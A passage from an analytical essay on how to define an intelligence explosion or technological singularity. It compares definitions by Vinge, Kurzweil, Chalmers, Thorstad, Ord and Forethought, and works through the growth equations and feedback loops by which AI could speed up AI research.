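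The outcome also depends on the assumptions. If a given amount of research effort yields too little new capability, automation continues but progress levels off early. If AI never learns to devise whole research programs or operate data centers, those jobs limit the speed of everything else. If progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, people remain central, even though research may move very fast.

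None of these scenarios becomes false if a different one happens. Critics can fault a scenario if its assumptions are implausible or contradict each other, or if its outcome does not follow from them. Sandberg similarly says that mathematical models of the singularity may be less useful for their predictions than for showing how changing an assumption changes the result.

Unlike an event, a hypothesis can be wrong. The two differ in roughly the way that events and facts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Julius Caesar, whose death happened in one city and one year, whereas the fact that he died holds everywhere and at all times. Similarly, an intelligence explosion would take place somewhere, over some period, but the claim that one will take place has no location or duration. Calling an event hypothetical does not make it a hypothesis. A hypothetical earthquake,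 for example, would still have a date and a magnitude.

Some claims about intelligence explosions are hard to prove false because of their wording. "There will be an intelligence explosion" has no deadline, so no observation in any particular year can refute it. Good made two claims that are easier to test. He claimed that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that such a machine would set off an explosion. No such machine existed by the end of 2000, which counted against the first claim but left the second untested.

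Other claims survive because their supporters can explain away whatever happens. Toner and colleagues found this on both sides at their workshop. If people who expect slow progress point out that AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expect fast progress can answer that the models only lack good software tools and will soon catch up. If AI automates a larger share of research tasks, those who expect fast progress see a feedback loop getting stronger, while the others reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance. It would help if each side said beforehand what result would change its mind. For example, they could name a level of automation at which research should have sped up if the explosion hypothesis is right.

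### Wikipedia's changing first sentence

Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* has at least twice changed what kind of thing it says the singularity is. A copy that a blogger posted in September 2018 opened by calling it "the hypothesis that" the invention of artificial superintelligence will abruptly trigger runaway technological growth. A version from 2023 or later called it a hypothetical future point in time at which growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. By the fall of 2026, the article called it a hypothetical event in which growth accelerates beyond human control.

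The 2018 sentence passes the hypothesis test because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence and technological growth continued at its old pace. But the usual questions about the singularity, such as whether it is near or when it will arrive, make no sense if the singularity is a hypothesis that people first put forward decades ago. The big bang theory and the big bang have separate names to avoid this confusion between a hypothesis and an event.

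The 2018 article does not keep to its own definition. One sentence has a future superintelligence "trigger a singularity," which makes the singularity an event. Another gives a condition "for the singularity to continue," which makes it a process. A third refers to "the time of" the singularity.

The later versions define the singularity as something that could have a date. The version with a point in time describes a process boundary, where the process is technological growth. The 2026 version is closer to an accomplishment, because growth has to accelerate for a while before it passes beyond control. The cause also changed. The 2018 definition included superintelligence, but the opening sentences of both later versions mention only technological growth. A world with runaway growth but no superintelligent machine would therefore count as a singularity under the 2026 definition but not under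 the 2018 one.

### The four questions applied to other definitions

In his 1993 essay, Vinge calls the Singularity an "event" and treats it as one, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Whether his definition passes the date test depends on which of his two statements of the "essence" a reader accepts. If the essence is superhuman intelligence, the Singularity happens when the first such mind comes into existence, and its builders might be able to record the date. If the essence is the intellectual runaway, it makes more sense to ask how fast the process is going than when it happened.

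Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a "future period," which makes it a change. A period has a start, an end and a pace, so it cannot happen on a single date. His well-known date of 2045 marks a threshold that does not appear in his definition. According to Wikipedia, he chose it as the time when he expects machine intelligence to far exceed the sum of all human brainpower. The economy and daily life could change beyond recognition well before or long after machines passed that threshold.

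Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, also defines the singularity as a period "of significantly accelerated technological advancements" that fundamentally changes the human condition on a timescale relevant to an individual's lifespan. A reader can apply this definition by measuring how quickly major breakthroughs follow one another. Erden then describes the singularity as a process by the end of which many material problems will have been solved, as a critical threshold similar to a phase transition, and as the continuation of a rise in complexity that began with evolution. The first two descriptions are compatible because a process can contain a threshold. The third is harder to reconcile with the definition. If the singularity continues a trend that is billions of years old, the definition needs a further criterion for when the "significantly accelerated" part begins.

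An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, describes an intelligence explosion as a "hypothesized event" in which an AI rapidly attains superhuman ability by a process of recursive self-improvement. This describes an accomplishment fairly well, since it includes both a process and its endpoint, the attainment of superhuman ability. The definition lets people date the explosion, provided that someone says what counts as superhuman ability, and ask how far along the process is. It excludes an explosion that stops short of the superhuman level.

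AISafety.info introduces all its terms as names for "future processes" that could rapidly result in superintelligence. It then defines a singularity as a future time, an intelligence explosion as a scenario, and a sharp left turn as an event. "Scenario" here has its everyday meaning of a possible situation, since the definition gives no assumptions and nobody would check it for consistency. The loose wording does little harm in a short introduction, but it would do more in a bet, where the two sides could agree on the wording and still disagree about whether the process had to be finished by the deadline.

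### What the classification changes

The category decides what evidence is relevant, and whether it makes sense to ask for a date, a probability or a percentage complete.

| | Evidence that counts | Date | Probability | Partial occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Proof that the moment has come | One date | The chance that it happens by a given time | No |
| Change | A series of measurements | A start and an end, both often vague | The chance that it reaches a given stage or speed by a given time | Yes |
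| Scenario | Signs that its assumptions hold, and checks that its steps follow | Only inside the description | Very low for any detailed scenario | The world may match some parts of it |
| Hypothesis | Results that rival claims predict differently | None, though the claim may mention one | The chance that it is true | No, though one half of a double claim may be true |

The Associated Press reported that Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development. The meaning of this figure depends on whether it is used to assess an event, a change, a scenario or a hypothesis. If recursive self-improvement is defined as the moment when AI takes over all of the work, the figure shows only that the moment had not come. If it is defined as a change, the figure is one measurement, and at least one more is needed to find the rate. In an explosion scenario, the figure is relevant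 to the assumption that AI will automate a growing share of the work. It supports the hypothesis that automation leads to an explosion only if people who reject that hypothesis would have expected a different number.

A detailed scenario can be unlikely even when each of its parts is likely. If an account of the next five years depends on ten independent developments, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent (0.8^10). Adding more detail lowers that chance further, although it may make the story more convincing. Toner and colleagues report disagreement over how likely explosion scenarios are, but they are referring to a whole family of scenarios that share one outcome. The likelihood of that shared outcome is a question about an event or a hypothesis, and it can have a reasonable answer even when every individual scenario is unlikely.

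The question "How far along is it?" also needs care, because a percentage requires a fixed total. Suppose that AI research consists of 100 tasks and that AI does 50 of them. A few years later, AI does 90 of the original 100, but progress has created 50 new tasks that only people can do. Automation has risen from 50 to 90 percent of the original list but only to 60 percent of the current one, and people now have 60 tasks to do instead of 50. Toner and colleagues call this pattern the "expanding pie." Because of it, a company and its critics could correctly report very different degrees of completion from the same records.

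### Onsets that nobody can date

The Industrial Revolution is the usual comparison for a change of this size. It didn't begin on a particular day, although its name makes it sound like an event. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the patent was one step among many. Historians commonly place the start in the second half of the eighteenth century, and they would disagree about the exact year.

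Even when a process has no precise start date, some dates fall before it began and others fall after. The Industrial Revolution had clearly not begun in Britain in 1650, and it was clearly under way in 1850. People can therefore give the start as a range, from the last date at which the process plainly had not started to the first at which it plainly had. They can argue about how wide the range should be, and if they need a single date, they can agree on one by convention.

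In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball calls the automation of AI research probably the most important thing that will happen in AI over the coming year. He finds it frustrating to discuss because it is unlikely to "happen" in one recognizably discrete event and, in an important sense, is already happening. He adds that nearly all of it will take place out of public view.

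Ball's argument combines two problems. The first is that automation may spread gradually, with no single moment when it happens. Only this problem concerns whether automation is an event or a gradual change. The second is that outsiders may miss a moment that does exist, because the companies do not publish it or because progress is already too fast for most people to follow. Ball compares the public to a bystander who sees one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300, and hardly notices a difference. More disclosure would help with secrecy and poor measurement, but it would not produce a date for something that has no sharp beginning.

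Toner and colleagues describe how secrecy could make a process look like an event. Research might speed up enormously inside AI companies with few visible effects, until the resulting systems begin to operate outside and suddenly have a very large impact. The public would date the change to a particular week, even though employees had watched it happen over a couple of hectic years.

Ball's claim that automation will be gradual is persuasive, since companies hand over research work a piece at a time. But the acceleration need not be gradual. If a share p of the work is automated and takes no time, while the rest goes at its old pace, research goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast.

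| Share of the work automated | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

This is a simple form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how the slowest parts of a system limit the whole. If automation rose from zero by one percentage point a month, research speed would take more than four years to double, but only nine months to go from ten times its original level to a hundred times. Real research has other limits, such as the supply of computer chips, so these multiples are far too high as forecasts. But they show how a steady change in one quantity, automation, can produce something close to an event in another, research speed.

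Research could also be fully automated without an intelligence explosion. Ball cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the figure that human-driven research at an AI company yields efficiency gains of about 400 percent a year. With ten times as many researchers, most of them machines, the gain might rise to 4,000 percent, but Ball thinks that unlikely. If human researchers were already finding most of the worthwhile gains, it might only double to 800 percent, or rise by a fifth to 480 percent. An increase to 480 percent would not deserve the name "explosion," even if automation were complete. Ball's essay is therefore good evidence that the automation of research has no single date, but much weaker evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would have one.

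### Naming a process as one event afterwards

One reply is that this matters little, because people routinely treat long processes as single events. The Second World War lasted six years and contained millions of smaller events, yet historians count it as one war and discuss its causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes activities and accomplishments among events in the broad sense, and Jarrar and Ceusters list "war" and "conference" among the events for which English has no ordinary verb. If an intelligence explosion takes place between, say, 2027 and 2033, historians will presumably give it a name and start and end dates, and it will be reasonable to call it an event.

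The reply is right about language, which is a reason not to dismiss Vinge or Wikipedia's editors for using the word. But it is less helpful to anyone living through the process. A soldier in 1618 could know that a war had begun in Bohemia, but not that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because that description depends on what happened over the next thirty years.

The same difficulty affects any definition of an intelligence explosion that depends on what happens later. Imagine two worlds in which AI progress is identical until the end of 2027. Progress then levels off in the first world, but in the second it continues until machines far exceed people at nearly everything. Historians in the second world may well write that an explosion began in 2026, while those in the first will write that none did. No measurement taken in 2026 could distinguish the two worlds, so deciding that year whether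 an explosion has begun, in the historians' sense, requires a forecast of later progress.

A definition that doesn't include an end point avoids this problem. Whether AI is speeding up AI research, and whether that speedup is growing, are questions about the present, and their answers would be the same in both worlds until the end of 2027. However, a "yes" gives less assurance about the future. An acceleration that people correctly identify in 2026 may be over by 2028, and it would still have been an intelligence explosion if capability rose fast enough to meet the definition.

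## Saying what grows and through which feedback loop

People have to agree on what capability means before they can decide whether it has risen fast enough to count as an explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, divides any singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a break in human history. He chooses the general intelligence of artificial agents as his quantity. Other writers choose different quantities, and some of these could rise a thousandfold while general intelligence hardly changed.

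| What grows | How someone might measure it | What could stay the same meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | No agreed scale | Daily life, if few people use the machines |
| Performance on tasks | Share of a set of tasks completed | Ability at anything outside the set |
| Efficiency | Computing needed for a fixed result | Quality of the best result |
| Amount of AI labor | Number of human-equivalent workers the chips can run | Ability of each worker |
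| Economic output | Gross domestic product | Machine intelligence, if existing machines merely spread |
| Change in society | No agreed scale | Machine capability, if people are still adopting older machines |

A definition of an intelligence explosion also needs to include the cause of the growth. Effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it, has recently grown about tenfold a year. A definition based only on very fast growth in effective compute might count those years as an intelligence explosion, even though people did most of the work behind the growth.

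### Growth in efficiency without growth in intelligence

Ord points out that much of the recent mathematical work on intelligence explosions is about efficiency. The modelers assume an AI system that can already do research as well as a person. The amount of AI labor is then the available computing power multiplied by the software's efficiency. If a company's chips can run 10,000 of these researchers, and the researchers halve the computing power each one needs, the same chips can run 20,000. The larger workforce then looks for the next improvement. After ten doublings there are about 10 million researchers, each still only as good at research as the original ones.

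Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labor explosion, and he sees the lack of models of an actual intelligence explosion as an important gap. He thinks the efficiency models still give something like a lower bound, because the artificial researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That seems right, but only if AI becomes as good as human researchers, which the models assume and can't show.

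The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) drew a similar distinction earlier, in *The Singularity*, between an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion, in which machines design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. Either could happen without the other. He credits the idea of a speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who also discussed a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. A labor explosion in Ord's sense can be a population explosion or a speed explosion, since spare computing power can run more copies or faster ones.

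How much the distinction matters in practice is debatable. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, even if its algorithms were no better than a person's. He concedes that extra speed is hard to separate from extra intelligence, and suggests stipulating which improvements count. A labor explosion is an intelligence explosion if "capability" means what all of a company's machines can do together, but not if it means the ability of the best single system.

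Some researchers would reject the contrast. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn many different skills efficiently. Ord describes this as capability per unit of input, where the inputs may include training data and computing power. On that view, a system that learns the same skills from a tenth of the data has become more intelligent, even though it can't do anything new.

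Even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that was good at everything. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where answers can't be checked this way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against a feedback loop that depends on original research, but weaker evidence against rapid efficiency gains. It is easy to check whether a program trains a model to the same standard in half the time, so efficiency could grow very fast while humans still did most open-ended research.

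### Whether intelligence is a quantity at all

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion has three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if such AI exists, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if this more intelligent AI exists, there will soon be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he assumes that no "defeaters," such as disasters or a decision to stop, intervene. The final step depends on his "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

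Every step requires a scale for comparing minds. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence has a single dimension, along which all intelligent agents could be ranked. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites earlier objections to the concepts of intelligence and generality, going back to 1981.

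Which of two AI systems ranks higher can depend on how their abilities are weighted, even if the abilities themselves stay the same. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in persuasion, while another scores 60 and 80. If both subjects count equally, the second system has the higher average, 70 to 65. If mathematics counts three times as much as persuasion, the first has the higher average, 77.5 to 65.

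People who agree on the order could still disagree about the size of the steps. Ord's example is the chess Elo rating, which is a logarithm of playing strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds, and it isn't clear that either description is better.

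This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs, in which computing power grew exponentially but performance grew only linearly. He takes this as a sign that intelligence grows far more slowly than computing power. But the survey measured chess and Go performance by Elo rating, and a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The results from the other three fields are harder to dismiss.

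Thorstad is more convincing when he asks what a large number on such a scale would mean. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor count, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. He argues that anyone who claims this has to explain what kind of intelligence they mean and why more of it should make a machine proportionately better at designing other machines.

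Chalmers anticipated part of this, accepting that any measure on which his argument works almost certainly has a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that roughly match people's intuitions, so that most people would recognize a machine with a very high score as far more intelligent than themselves.

### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

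His bolder answer is to remove intelligence from the argument. He replaces it with two capacities, G and H, and needs only three assumptions:

1. G amplifies itself: a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it.
2. People can create systems with more G than people have.
3. H is something people care about, and a large enough increase in G will always produce some increase in H.

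If nothing intervenes, G explodes and H explodes with it. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific kind of reasoning for H. The argument then no longer requires a ranking of all minds. A careful definition may need both quantities, because G drives the loop and H makes the result matter, and some choices of H may not grow with G. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise with G than that the capacity to be happy would.

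Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument but attacks the growth assumptions. He argues that ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and resources and physical laws impose limits. A claim as extraordinary as sustained explosive growth therefore needs extraordinary evidence, and he thinks Chalmers offers very little. As his main example, Chalmers says that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

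Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't help, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that he was only slightly better at design than an average person.

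The point about Turing's machines matters less in 2026, when AI systems do much of the design work at AI companies. Something like G clearly exists in machines. But nobody knows whether an AI researcher that is 10 percent better builds a successor that is also 10 percent better, and we can't find out from the Turing example.

Chalmers thought the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on this thesis, and in 2012 he regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it. Several had instead attacked the concept of intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought that AI would lack understanding, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that any measure people devised would be too human-centered. Chalmers answered that the argument works just as well with "understanding" in place of "intelligence," and that a human-centered measure at least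 captures something humans care about.

These replies deal with the complaint about the word, but proportionality has to be shown separately for each new quantity. After a teacher in one of his audiences remarked that Good's reasoning about designing machines might also apply to teaching people, Chalmers wrote a parody of Good in which a "superteacher" teaches even better teachers, who do the same in turn, leading to a "teaching explosion." But he points out that a teacher who is 10 percent better than a colleague doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching.

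### Three loops through which AI could improve AI

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, avoids much of this dispute by measuring progress in effective compute. It describes three loops, which differ in the work that AI takes over.

In the software loop, AI does the research and engineering at AI companies. It finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. The company uses these to train a new model, which continues the research. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Factories use the new technology to make faster chips, and companies run more capable AI on them. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.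 More factories make more chips, and the AI that runs on them designs better robots.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Months to refit factories, then many months to make the chips | About 65% | About 6 |
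| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 5 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so software has room to improve by a factor of about a trillion. The percentages are rough judgments about what would happen after full automation if regulation, conflict and other human obstacles didn't get in the way. A loop accelerates if doubling the input more than doubles the output, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. Chip production scores highest because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots pushes the output above double. Software scores lowest because estimates disagree on whether doubling the input more than doubles the output.

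Forethought and Thorstad draw opposite lessons from similar evidence about chips. Thorstad notes that semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so Moore's law continued only because labor and capital increased enormously. Forethought reports that each doubling of research inputs brought about five doublings in computing power per dollar. These findings are compatible, since an 18-fold increase in effort is only a little over four doublings. If the number of components on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, or about five times per doubling of effort. Ideas became much harder to find, but the returns were still far above the threshold for acceleration.

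That doesn't refute Thorstad, who mainly argues that growth would have to continue over many orders of magnitude. Forethought also expects lower returns when only research labor doubles, and as chips approach physical limits. But a fall in research productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion.

The estimates of how much room there is for growth are less certain. For software, Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 calculations to train, while a human learns with the equivalent of about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would cut training computation by five orders of magnitude, and the brain shows that such efficiency is possible. The other seven orders of magnitude estimated for software are a guess about how far it could go beyond the brain. For chip technology, the current kind of chip allows only about two of the estimated six orders of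 magnitude. Chip production could grow by a further nine orders of magnitude if people or machines captured all of the sun's energy.

These factors also sound more dramatic than the gains in capability they would bring. If effective compute continues to translate into capability as it has in recent years, a trillionfold improvement in software would equal about four jumps the size of the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. Whether that is an explosion depends on whether the definition uses software improvement or capability, and on how quickly the jumps arrive.

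### Why one explosion would look sudden and another gradual

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the order the table lists them. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on skills that experts pass on to apprentices. Chip production needs advanced robots. Earlier loops keep running when later ones begin, so Forethought distinguishes three types of explosion.

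| Type of explosion | Loops involved | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | About 75% | About 18 |
| Full-stack | All three | About 90% | About 23 |

These explosions would look so different because their feedback loops have different delays. Suppose that training a model takes three months and building a chip factory takes three years. In three years, the software loop could repeat twelve times and the production loop once. A software explosion could therefore start and finish within months, using chips that already exist. It would still be a process, but one so short that people would probably remember it as an event that happened in a particular year.

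A full-stack explosion might begin at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, so there would be no break in the trend at first. Progress would speed up as the robots multiplied, and eventually effective compute might double every few months or faster. Because this type has the most room to grow, it could end up far bigger than a software explosion despite its slow start. It would also be hard to hide, since it requires mines, power plants and factories in many countries, whereas a software explosion could take place inside one company.

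The types can also follow one another. In Forethought's bumpy scenario, a software explosion slows down after about three orders of magnitude, and the chip loops slowly take over after a delay. An observer might think the intelligence explosion had ended before a second one began. In the rapid scenario, the software explosion covers six orders of magnitude or more and produces technology that shortens the delays in the other loops, so there is no noticeable pause.

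Forethought acknowledges that counting three loops is somewhat arbitrary. Chip technology, for example, could count as two, because new chip designs can often go into production without delay, while a better chip-printing machine has to be built and installed first. For a definition, the number of loops matters less than whether the author says which ones count, because "AI improving AI" could refer to a program that rewrites its own instructions overnight or to a robot that pours concrete for a factory.

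### An explosion in capability without a singularity in society

All of these loops end in better or more plentiful AI. Kapoor and colleagues address what happens next. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that society will change at a pace set more by human and organizational change than by progress in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even electricity and the internet, despite their enormous effects, were "normal" technologies in this sense.

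Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, an AI that cuts the search to a week reduces patients' wait from twelve years to about eight. Discovery becomes about 200 times faster, but the whole process becomes only 1.5 times faster.

Suppose that AI takes over all software research at one company in January 2028, and that effective compute rises a millionfold by December without any new chips. That is about six years of growth at the recent rate. This would be an intelligence explosion, because machines improving machines would have caused a rapid rise in capability. But suppose also that in 2029 the new drugs are still in trials, courts and schools work much as before, and most companies haven't decided how to use the models they bought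 in 2027. People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about whether a singularity had occurred. Kurzweil defines the singularity as an irreversible transformation of human life, so by his definition it would not have. Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself, so by his definition it would have, provided that the machines had become superintelligent.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute to many heads of AI companies the opposing view that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. They call this view technological determinism. The example of medicine doesn't rule it out. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing and whether regulators could work differently, so they don't regard eight years as fixed. Their argument is strongest for changes that need the consent of patients, voters or employees. It is weaker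 for harm, since someone who uses AI to attack a computer network doesn't wait for institutions to adapt. Ord worries that recursive self-improvement would speed up AI relative to society's ability to understand and respond to it, in which case slow institutions would be part of the danger.

AI capability could run furthest ahead of social change in a software explosion, which needs almost nothing from the outside world except electricity. A full-stack explosion would necessarily affect society as it progressed, because its feedback loop includes mines, building sites and power grids. It would also depend on permits, land and public consent, the kinds of obstacle that Forethought's 90 percent figure excludes. If organizations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues argue, that would delay the effects of a software explosion, but it could prevent a full-stack explosion from accelerating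 at all.

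## Choosing the shape of growth that counts

If AI capability doubled every year for ten years, it would grow about a thousandfold, which many people would call an explosion even though the percentage growth rate stayed constant. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes an intelligence explosion as a period of "very rapid and accelerating" AI progress that results in significantly superhuman AI, so steady doubling would not count. Some mathematical models contain a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Anyone who defines an explosion by the shape of its growth has to decide whether to require only fast steady growth, acceleration, or a curve that reaches infinity.

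### From steady growth to infinity

Many models of AI improving AI use some version of one equation, which Ord takes as his starting point:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising. The constant k sets the pace. The exponent r determines how much current capability affects the speed of progress, since doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r.

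When r is 0, the speed doesn't depend on A, so A rises in a straight line. When r is ½, doubling A raises the speed by 41 percent, so A grows faster over time, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. The table shows how A grows when it starts at 2 and k is 1.

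| Time | r = 0 | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.37 | 2.57 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.40 | 2.61 | 2.98 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 2.49 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.77 | 3.30 | Infinite |

The last column follows the formula A = 1/(0.5 − t). Its slope is 1/(0.5 − t)², which equals A², as the equation requires. At t = 0.5 the formula divides by zero. A takes 0.25 units of time to go from 2 to 4, then 0.125 to reach 8, then 0.0625 to reach 16. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into half a unit of time. This is a finite-time singularity, and the curve approaches a vertical asymptote at t = 0.5.

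Any exponent above 1, not just 2, makes A infinite in a finite time. From the same starting point, this takes about 9.3 units of time with r at 1.1 and about 99 with r at 1.01. If this equation were the right one, defining an explosion by acceleration and defining it by infinity would cover the same cases.

### What the equation implies for AI research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply a version of the equation to software research fully automated by AI. The speed of progress depends on the amount of research labor, with an exponent λ that measures how much extra labor helps, and on β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Better software supplies more AI labor. When labor rises in proportion to the software level, the growth equation has the exponent 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates if λ is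 greater than β.

Chan and colleagues use the letter r for a different number, the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is roughly how many times the quality of software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point, but their values can differ elsewhere. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2.

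Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, if software quality first takes 4.5 months to double, each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate that the same curve reaches infinity after 19 months, so in the model an infinite amount of progress happens in the final two months. Chan and colleagues don't use that part of the curve, and they write that such models "break down in the limit."

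The date at which the curve reaches infinity is also sensitive to λ. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and the ratio λ/β stays the same, the curve reaches infinity after about 26 months instead of 19.

### Faster than every exponential, yet never infinite

Ord shows that acceleration and infinity go together in these models only because the equation raises A to a power. He replaces kA^r with any function f(A) that stays positive. Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

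t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, A becomes infinite at that time; otherwise it never does. For f(A) = A² and a starting level of 2, the total is ½, as in the table.

Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But the integral is infinite, because A takes about 0.69 units of time to square itself however large it already is, and it would have to square itself infinitely many times to become infinite. Starting from 2, it reaches 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than 4 billion after about 3.5 units of time.

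The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones make the same distinction in their work on AI and economic growth. In their Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. The equation dA/dt = A log A gives a Type I explosion, and dA/dt = A² gives a Type II explosion.

Few equations of this kind produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. A log A does, but A(log A)² reaches infinity on a definite date, and A^0.99 log A eventually grows more slowly than an exponential. Ord thinks A log A is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. But he accepts that duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push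 growth out of this narrow range. Ord found that Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the Singularity, had preferred the same equation in 2003. Kurzweil doubted that there would be a mathematical singularity because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Rising growth rates therefore don't show that a curve will reach infinity. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold. It could keep growing this way forever without becoming infinite.

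### Growth that goes round a loop

All of these equations treat progress as continuous, as if every small gain in capability immediately sped up research. In practice, a new model can speed up research only after AI has helped design it and the company has trained it. Ord compares this loop to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People hardly notice steps that short, but each cycle of AI development can take months or years.

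The squared rule behaves very differently in steps. Suppose that each trip round the loop adds A² to A:

2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

The continuous version became infinite at t = 0.5, but the stepped version never does, because each trip adds a finite amount and only a finite number of trips fit before any given date. If a trip took three months, A would have more than 400,000 digits after five years but would still be finite. Growth that accelerates without reaching infinity was rare among the continuous equations, but when loops have a fixed length, all accelerating growth is of this kind.

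Infinity is possible only if the loop gets shorter. Ord calls the time taken to go round it once the generation time, and he proves that A becomes infinite on a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times, added together, come to a finite total.
2. The gains in A, added together, grow without limit.

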